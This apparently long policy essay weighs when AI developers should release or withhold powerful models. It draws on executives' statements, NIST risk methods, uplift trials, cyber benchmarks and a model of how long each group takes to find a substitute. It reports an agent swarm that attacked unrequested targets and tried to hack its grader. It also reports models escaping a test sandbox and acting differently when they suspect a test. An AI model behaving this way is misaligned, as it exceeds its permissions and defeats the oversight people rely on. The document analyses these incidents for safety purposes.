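In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic head Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them why.

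This is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting. It also seems more convincing for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, than for those that require a lot, such as holding back a finished product for six months. Amodei himself says the race to the bottom is very real.

Hassabis would have preferred to avoid the race. He told the Stanford audience that, if he could have waved a magic wand, scientists would have developed general AI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where they could criticise each other's ideas and try to understand each step. General AI might have arrived ten years later that way. Meanwhile, researchers could have used parts of the work to make specialised tools like AlphaFold, so patients wouldn't have had to wait ten years for every benefit. The success of chatbots turned AI into an important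 commercial technology and ended any chance of this.

His plan is a partial reply to people who say that delay causes deaths. It works well for medicine if specialised tools can do most of what a general model would do. It is less useful to the hospital's software supplier, because a specialised tool for finding flaws would be about as dangerous as a general model that can find them.

### From slower release to slower development

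Facebook's motto is about what a company releases to its users. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack happened during an evaluation, with no customers involved, so a later release date wouldn't have prevented it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He admits that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason is that AI increasingly helps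 build the next generation of AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about summer 2026.

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. To him, trying to make AI safe by studying the weak models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the objection that waiting achieves nothing by itself, as long as companies spend the time on safety research.

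He considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

Amodei had written about the dangers before, including in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. His September essay lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In Part 2, he argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

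This describes hosted models well, but users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the most important choice for those is whether to publish them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported pacing within days of the September essay. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports his view that earlier safety policies at AI companies had focused mainly on deploying finished models, and that companies now needed to pay more attention to how they develop and evaluate models. He said pacing would mean accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, but it didn't mean stopping. He also said no amount of competitive pressure on American companies should justify recklessness.

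On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a post called "People must remain in control of the future". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their argument that people could lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, even if it had exactly the goals its developers intended. They therefore proposed limits, which could rise over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and safeguards that developers must have in place before passing certain thresholds.

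Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes passages from the post explaining that the standards should be shared because a more cautious company is otherwise at a competitive disadvantage. Hassabis had said much the same at Stanford six months earlier. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman has also said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four.

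### Altman's earlier case for early release

Altman used to be better known for wanting people to have powerful tools soon. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that putting great tools in people's hands leads to widely shared benefits, as Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI στρέφει την προσοχή του στην Τεχνητή «υπερ-νοημοσύνη»* reports. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* takes its title from principles he published in April 2026. The phrase is close to "break things", the second half of what Facebook told its engineers, although OpenAI also tests its models before releasing them.

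His recent position builds on a distinction that OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already made between current systems and superintelligence. That document compared the risks of current systems to those of other internet technologies and considered society's usual ways of handling them appropriate. For superintelligence, it said that "we can't just be reactive" and suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. The proposals of November 2026 apply the stricter approach that OpenAI had reserved for superintelligence. The company seems to have changed its estimate of how soon that approach is needed.

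Altman has another reason for broad access besides finding faults. In an August 2026 podcast, he worried that a few companies might end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes the related claim that a future in which many people share power is safer. On this view, it is also dangerous for a company to keep its best model for itself and a few partners.

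In September he named loss of control and concentration of power as dangers to avoid. Restricting a release can reduce misuse but concentrate power further. Limiting how capable models become avoids this problem because nobody has the stronger model, but it only works if the other leading developers accept the same limit.

### How far the comparison with social media holds

In Athens, Hassabis said that AI developers should learn from social media, where companies moved fast before they understood the "second and third-order effects". He was replying to the moderator, who had described a young adult who confided in a chatbot before taking their own life. Just before that, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, had spoken about teenagers' mental health.

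The first-order effect of a social media feed might be that people see their friends' photos. A second-order effect is that they spend two more hours a day on their phones, and a third-order effect is that school life changes because nearly every teenager does this. A company that tests the feed on a few hundred people for a week will notice the first effect, might notice the second and will almost certainly miss the third.

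The comparison with social media works well for harm to ordinary chatbot users. Companies compete for users in both markets, and a chatbot that flatters people may keep them coming back, much as an engaging feed does. The harm is spread over millions of people, so it shows up slowly. By then the product is entrenched, and the company earns money from the feature that causes the harm.

However, the history of social media is a weak argument for testing before release. No trial in Facebook's early years could have shown what the site would do to a generation of teenagers or to the politics of a country it had not yet reached. TIME criticizes the company for being unprepared when the harms appeared, so Facebook also failed to fix things later, as its approach had promised. This history seems to support watching for harm after release, and being willing to give up revenue to correct it, as much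 as it supports delaying release.

The comparison is much weaker for deliberate misuse. Social media can harm teenagers in general only if very many of them use it, and surveys of users would eventually reveal a rise in anxiety. One gang with the flaw-finder can shut down a hospital, and user surveys wouldn't reveal what it was doing. A small group can also incite genocide, but the people who did so on Facebook needed its audience, so they had to leave their posts on Facebook's computers, where the company could have found and deleted them. An exploit works without the model provider's computers, and the provider can't delete it from the gang's laptop.

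Theft also has different consequences for AI labs. Facebook's code would be worth very little to a thief without Facebook's users, but somebody who steals a model's weights gets nearly everything the model can do and can run it without any of the provider's monitoring. A single security failure could therefore give a hostile state a working copy of the model, a risk social media companies never had to worry about with their own products.

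In Dublin, Hassabis made a comparison that is more relevant to dual-use risks. He said AI companies had a lot to learn from how people in biology and the nuclear sector secure critical systems. Inspectors can't weigh a model as they weigh uranium, but people in those fields assume that a few users may be hostile and that some materials need guarding.

### Opponents of a coordinated slowdown

"Move fast and break things" was Facebook's motto, but Zuckerberg accepts that a company should sometimes wait. In *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), the news site ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, but also pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His disagreement with Amodei seems to be about whether companies should slow down together.

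The obvious objection to letting each company decide when to deploy is the prisoners' dilemma Hassabis describes. Meta delayed without an industry-wide agreement, which is some evidence against the strictest version of the dilemma, in which no company would wait alone. But we don't know from this whether Meta would wait repeatedly, or for a year, while its rivals kept releasing.

President Donald Trump objects to government restraint on AI more generally. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he promised never to hold the technology back (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). But he backed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators.

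Rivalry with China is one argument for such a position, and the heads of AI companies take it seriously. Hassabis describes a race between countries on top of the race between companies. In Athens, Mitsotakis drew the opposite conclusion from the rivalry. He said that if whoever builds the most powerful model first wins, nobody has an incentive to regulate, so the United States and China will need some understanding about the risks.

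Supporters of open models can use Altman's worry about concentrated power against him. If it is dangerous for a few companies to control AI, that is a reason to publish the weights, which spreads control further than selling access does because a provider can close a customer's account at any time. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* made a similar point about his April 2026 principles, which promised people access to AI but didn't describe a variety of competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain central while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. The November post partly answers this criticism by supporting an industry in which many companies succeed.

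They can also reply to Hassabis that keeping a model closed achieves less than he hopes. He told Perrigo in 2025 that open models were "pretty good", and he said at Stanford that after a few months the public gets roughly what the leading labs have. If so, withholding a model mostly gives people time to prepare. A few months may be enough for the maintainer of the hospital program to find and patch the worst flaws, but probably not to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen and give it to everyone who needs it. Hassabis's question about bad actors is therefore harder to answer for biology.

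### Running the race they criticise

Critics say these leaders are taking part in the race they complain about. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies kept releasing advanced models after the public calls to slow down.

The criticism of Hassabis goes back to early 2022, when DeepMind published Chinchilla, research that showed how developers could get more capable models from the same amount of computing power. Hassabis told TIME that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous companies, and that DeepMind published partly because other people already knew about the effect. They may have known, but a company can use the same reasoning to justify almost any release, since in a close race somebody else usually knows.

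DeepMind also had an understanding with Google that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. Perrigo reports that this pledge no longer holds and that Google sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to armed forces. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, saying the world had become more dangerous and the technology was now widely available anyway. His reasons may be good, but a promise that a company can drop when the world becomes more dangerous offers little protection in a race.

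Hassabis usually answers such criticism with an argument about influence. He said in Athens that a company must be at the leading edge to shape how people develop AI and to understand what is coming. Amodei gives a similar reply and adds that he wants other companies to copy Anthropic's precautions. He admits that being ahead also "accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

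This reply could be true, but it would justify joining the race even if the company had no good influence. It is more convincing when a company can name something it gave up and something its rivals then changed. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". If a rival had slowed down in response, that would be better evidence for Amodei's theory than the pause alone.

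It also matters whether the speaker has any say in the lab's decisions. TIME reports that DeepMind spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling its AI, until Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in 2021. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its operations, including the Gemini models. 9to5Google reported that Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, two weeks before Hassabis spoke in Dublin. He may have had little say over the date, which would make him less hypocritical but his warnings a poor guide to what Google will do.

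### Self-interest and sound arguments

Caution can be profitable. A company that says its model is too dangerous for general release also tells investors that the model is powerful. Thierer argues that complicated rules can favour large companies over start-ups. Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026, is an obvious target for the suspicion that its caution is self-interested, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and "regulatory capture" (shaping rules for its own benefit).

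Rival leaders are also suspicious of each other. Hassabis complained at Stanford that some of his peers spoke with far too much certainty about the future of AI, and suggested that they might have ulterior motives such as raising money. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that people took Altman's warnings about concentrated power as a reference to Amodei. Hassabis himself had an interest in competitors waiting in 2022, because OpenAI was letting the public use its tools and DeepMind had not yet released a chatbot.

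Some of the proposals would protect smaller companies. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI proposed leaving models below a high capability threshold free of licences and audits, and Hassabis wants certification to depend on the risk. Rules like these would mostly burden the companies that ask for them, but they could still favour those companies over a newcomer about to cross the threshold.

Self-interest is also a poor guide to who is right, because people on every side have a financial stake. A company can profit from frightening its customers or from rushing out a model before anyone has tested it. Zuckerberg and Amodei both have businesses to protect. Dismissing arguments because of financial interest would mean ignoring almost everyone who builds these models on the question of when to release them.

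A speaker's sincerity matters most when other people can't check the claim. Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma argument is just as good if he only wanted his rivals to slow down, since anyone can examine its assumptions. Outsiders can also check some of the facts, as METR, an independent evaluation group, did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's forecast about the botnet is harder to assess because it depends partly on how fast models are improving inside companies like his. His financial interests are therefore a good reason to want a second opinion from someone who has seen the same evidence and has no financial stake in the company.

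## Finding out what a model adds to harm and to protection

The developer of the flaw-finding model has to estimate how much more harm people could do with it and how much better others could protect themselves. The 2025 NIST draft describes how to estimate the harm. The developer names a misuse and the people who might attempt it, tests whether the model has the necessary ability, compares the result with what those people could do without the model, and then tests the model again with its safeguards on. None of the draft's seven objectives is about measuring benefits, but a developer can estimate protection in much the same way.

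### Naming the misuse and the user

NIST recommends that, before training a model, developers find out how people have misused similar models already in use. The developer then writes "threat profiles", each describing who might misuse the model, what they would have to do, which of those tasks the model could help with and how harm would result.

One profile for the flaw-finder might describe a small gang with ordinary computer skills that wants a ransom from a hospital. The gang has to find a flaw, write a working exploit, get past the hospital's other defences, lock its files and collect the money without getting caught. The model could help a great deal with the first two steps and hardly at all with the last. A hostile state needs a separate profile because it already employs people who can write exploits. For the state, the developer would want to know whether the model finds flaws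 that experts miss. For the gang, it matters more whether a beginner gets further with the model than without it.

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. These estimates depend partly on facts unrelated to the model, such as how many people want to attack hospitals and how well hospitals keep backups. NIST warns that a company may also lack the expertise to judge some risks, because information about chemical and biological weapons can be closely guarded.

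A list of threat profiles leaves out threats that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

### Testing the ability

NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests. A model that can't solve simple exercises in finding software flaws is unlikely to help anyone break into a hospital's network. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer should run more realistic tests. The testers should try hard to make the model succeed, by rewording prompts, giving it extra software or fine-tuning it, because an attacker would do the same. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results.

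Cyber abilities suit this kind of testing because an exploit either works or doesn't. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic benchmark of 1,829 publicly known flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. The score rose by about a tenth, but the share of flaws missed fell by more than two-fifths, from 18.7 to 10.4 percent.

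Other tests check whether a model can exploit a flaw as well as find it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs servers and Android phones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), it developed working attacks for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166 with the same test system.

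A real attack consists of many such tasks in sequence. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. The whole attack succeeds about 19 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). If the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 72 percent of the time. A small improvement on separate tasks can therefore make a large improvement in complete attacks easy to miss.

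In April and May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied longer attacks using a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Completing such an attack shows that a model can plan and keep track of what it has found over a long task, but not that it could break into a defended network. A bank, for example, has software that cuts off infected machines and staff who watch for strange logins, so an attacker who makes an easily detected mistake at step 9 may be stopped before step 10.

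### Comparing with what people could do anyway

To measure uplift, researchers need to know how well people do the same task without the model. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI compare one model with another, so they show how fast models are improving but not how much a model would help the gang.

Biology has better evidence on uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The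 other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making success much rarer or more than doubling the success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. Because the actual rates were much lower, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

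The participants' partial progress is more informative. Among people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimate that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit is also possible.

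Hong and colleagues suggest that text may be a poor way to teach hands-on skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another part of the explanation in the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting lab work, and many requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41 percent, and manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis implied.

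The models in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They think a new trial could find more uplift. The 2025 trial is therefore rather weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Some of its conditions were also easier than a real attacker's, and others were harder. The participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately, while an attacker would have to obtain materials and join the steps together. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models and weren't allowed to study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

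Repeating the trial for every model would be difficult. METR (2026) puts its cost at $1.9 million, similar to that of a leading biology benchmark, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. Companies had released newer models before the results came out.

A developer can't determine how large the risk is from uplift alone, even if it is measured precisely. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds without a model, a 1.4-fold uplift adds less than one success per thousand attempts. If half succeed without a model, the same uplift adds 200. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can test that forecast by experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that five times the uplift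 means five times the risk.

### Small increments and the choice of baseline

NIST's draft covers marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has, and it directs developers to count existing models among those tools. The case for this standard is that withholding a model helps only if doing so limits what attackers can do. If a gang can find a flaw in a hospital's software with a free program, withholding the new model won't protect the hospital, and the software's supplier will lose a way to find the flaw first.

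However, each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new model increases the number of successful attacks by 10 percent, and each developer considers that acceptable. After ten releases there are about 2.6 times as many attacks, although nobody approved an increase of more than 10 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Two companies could each cite the other's last release to argue that their own adds little risk.

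Marginal risk still seems the right measure of what one company achieves by withholding one model. But it is a poor measure of the total danger from all models, which a government or hospital needs to know to plan its defences. A developer could report both by keeping one baseline fixed. The internet-only group in the trial by Hong and colleagues is such a baseline, because its members had no language models. A comparison between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 measures only the latest increase in risk.

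### Testing with the safeguards on

Infobae reports that OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, refused every task in a set involving exploits for known flaws when its filters were on. GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers can use, completed 95 percent of the tasks. The filters therefore make a difference for an ordinary user who asks plainly.

Attackers can disguise their requests, so NIST wants red teams to try to get past the safeguards, with at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have and enough time and skill to have a real chance of succeeding. Testers can't attack a real hospital or make a weapon, so they attempt a harmless substitute, which NIST says should be at least as easy as the real harm. If a good team fails at the substitute, an attacker will probably struggle to cause the real harm. But a red team may have only ten people and three weeks, while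 thousands of people can look for weaknesses after release and share what they find.

For this reason NIST recommends a "margin of safety", which should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives an example. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everybody. Anthropic hadn't found a critical "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, in Fable 5.1. It still chose a wider margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests.

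The margin hurts defenders, since a maintainer whose request the filter blocks gets no help from the stronger model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers the new safeguards just as robust. If so, more legitimate users get help at no extra risk. The drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the filter had started to miss attacks.

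### Estimating the protection

The developer estimates protection by naming a defender instead of an attacker and asking what that defender could do without the model. Firefox is a good case because its maker, Mozilla, works with several AI companies. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and that Mozilla started publishing fixes soon after receiving the reports. OpenAI also gave 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of Linux.

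These results are more convincing than a benchmark score because the flaws were real and people began to fix them. But there was no control group. Mozilla had worked with Anthropic's models all year, and might have found some of the 81 flaws with one of those models a month later. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, as saying that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

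An unnamed security firm came closer to measuring a marginal benefit. According to Anthropic, the firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. Each of the remaining bugs had been found by at least one other model, so an attacker with access to those models could have found them without Mythos. The comparison therefore also helps to estimate marginal risk.

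Finding a flaw in a hospital's software doesn't make the hospital safer until the flaw is fixed. The developer should therefore estimate how many flaws the software's makers repair and how long customers take to install the patches. A hospital that takes six months to install a patch gets no protection from the discovery during that time.

In biology, the same result can be both a benefit and a risk. Medical researchers routinely grow cells, so learning to do it six days sooner helps a student, but it could be dangerous if the learner wants to make a weapon. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured the gain in skill, and the estimate of who will use that skill has to come from the threat profile.

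### From test results to a decision

Developers use capability thresholds to connect test results to safeguards. OpenAI's main levels are High and Critical. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry at launch in July 2025, which activated the safeguards for that level, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

Infobae explains that a model rated Critical in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in real, well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and its successor Critical. The successor scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, up from 32.1 percent. OpenAI also stresses in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set. A score of 48.5 percent doesn't by itself establish whether a model is Critical, because someone has to judge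 whether success on test flaws would carry over to systems with good defences.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

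Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes its system card on two exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the virus exercise and 14 in the rare earths exercise said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

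These numbers suggest a large uplift, but they rely on people guessing how they would have done without the model. Such guesses may be unreliable. During a trial by Hong and colleagues, people without language models became more confident that a model would have helped them, while people who had one came to think it had helped less.

The work in Anthropic's exercises was less impressive. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research with little relevance. Anthropic again decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2. It then made Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, available to everybody and let organisations apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

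thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement is enough. The definition of CB-2 is also not fixed, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its changes. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold. But outsiders can't easily tell whether two models passed the same test unless the company applies the new definition to the old model as well.

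### When tests mislead

A test stops being useful once every new model passes it. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate task difficulty and model ability together. They found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks would hide much of that progress, because models can't improve on tasks they already get right.

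Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened "sandbox", an isolated computer environment. They could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the tasks, against 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Mythos 5.2 was also the recent Claude model that most often expressed suspicion that it was in a test.

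If Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test, the 3.1 percent figure could be too low for ordinary use. Anthropic says such suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict, so it also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal records, outside testers and studies of the model's inner workings. In its August report, the company had already acknowledged that awareness of tests might be more common than it believed. This awareness makes good behaviour and poor performance less reliable as evidence, but a working exploit is still good evidence of ability even if the model knew it was being tested.

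Another problem is that developers evaluate their own models. OpenAI designed and ran the tests behind most of its published figures for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a company called Frontier Design test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, but interpreted the results itself.

One dispute shows how much that last step matters. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in its September card for Opus 5.5 it reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace. thezvi reports that METR later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He therefore rejects the company's confidence that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, although he considers the two reasonably close. Because the estimate is so near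 the threshold, the conclusion depends heavily on who interprets it.

The policies meant to constrain these judgements leave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, because policies often used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

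The scores cover written commitments as of 2025, and a company may be more or less careful than its policy requires. Amodei has since called for mandatory independent testing, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An outside tester wouldn't have the same financial interest in a launch, but would still need a definition of "severe" to decide whether a model had passed.

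## Comparing the effects of releasing and restricting

The effect of withholding a model that finds software flaws depends on what people could use instead, so a developer can't determine it from the model's capabilities alone. A gang that can download a similar model next month is delayed by only a month, but a hospital supplier that has to wait two years for one loses much more.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release and restriction using a mathematical model. It treats withholding as a delay that lasts for each group until that group finds a substitute. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction can delay the defenders more than the attackers.

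### Three groups and their substitutes

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, have the means to get around restrictions on a model. They might steal its weights, buy access through an intermediary, "distil" the model by training another one on its answers, or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic misusers don't go to this trouble, but more of them appear as access gets cheaper and easier. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software, including the small supplier of hospital software.

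Each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate that Commey calls λ (lambda). The rate is constant, so a group that has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed next week than one that started yesterday. The average wait is 1/λ, so a rate of 2 a year means six months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates are added together. For example, a gang that could steal the weights at a rate of 0.3 a year and find a foreign model at 0.6 would have a total rate of 0.9.

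With a constant rate, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If the developer had released the model, the group would certainly have had the ability by then. So at time t, release adds on average

q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do, where q is how useful the model is to that group. This is the idea behind marginal risk, applied to one group at a time and to benefits as well as harms.

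### One year of restriction

Commey's illustrative baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders. Nobody has measured these rates. Suppose the model is equally useful to everyone and opportunists have almost no substitute for it. Release would then have made the following difference one year after the decision.

| Group | Rate λ (per year) | Average wait for a substitute | Release adds after one year |
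|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic misusers | about 0 | none in sight | about 1.0q |

Release helps the defenders more than it helps the sophisticated adversaries, because more of those adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. But it helps the opportunists most.

Deciding whether to release requires judging how much good or harm each group does with a unit of capability. Suppose that a unit does as much harm in the adversaries' hands as it does good in the defenders' hands, and that release causes no irreversible loss. The defenders' gain exceeds the adversaries' gain by 0.11q, so release is better than restriction only if a unit does less than 11 percent as much harm in the opportunists' hands as it does good in the defenders' hands. Each unit stands for a whole group,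 so the harm could exceed this threshold because opportunists are numerous or because they are skilled.

Choosing a different date hardly helps the case for release. With these rates, the difference between defenders and adversaries peaks at about 0.11q roughly 15 months after the decision and then shrinks. If the developer averages over the whole first year instead of using only its last day, the limit falls to about 7 percent. In Commey's baseline, the model is also somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, and a usefulness of 1 for opportunists, the limit after one year is under 5 percent.

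Changing the judgement about defenders affects the result much more. If a unit of capability does twice as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in an adversary's, releasing is better as long as a unit in an opportunist's hands does less than about 30 percent as much harm as a defender's does good. One could argue for such a ratio in software, because one patch can protect many customers, though only those who install it.

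Commey gives the reverse case, in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2. After one year, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders. At the other extreme, if a hostile state already had an equally good model, the developer would have to justify restriction by the opportunists it stops or the permanent losses it avoids.

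### How long substitutes take

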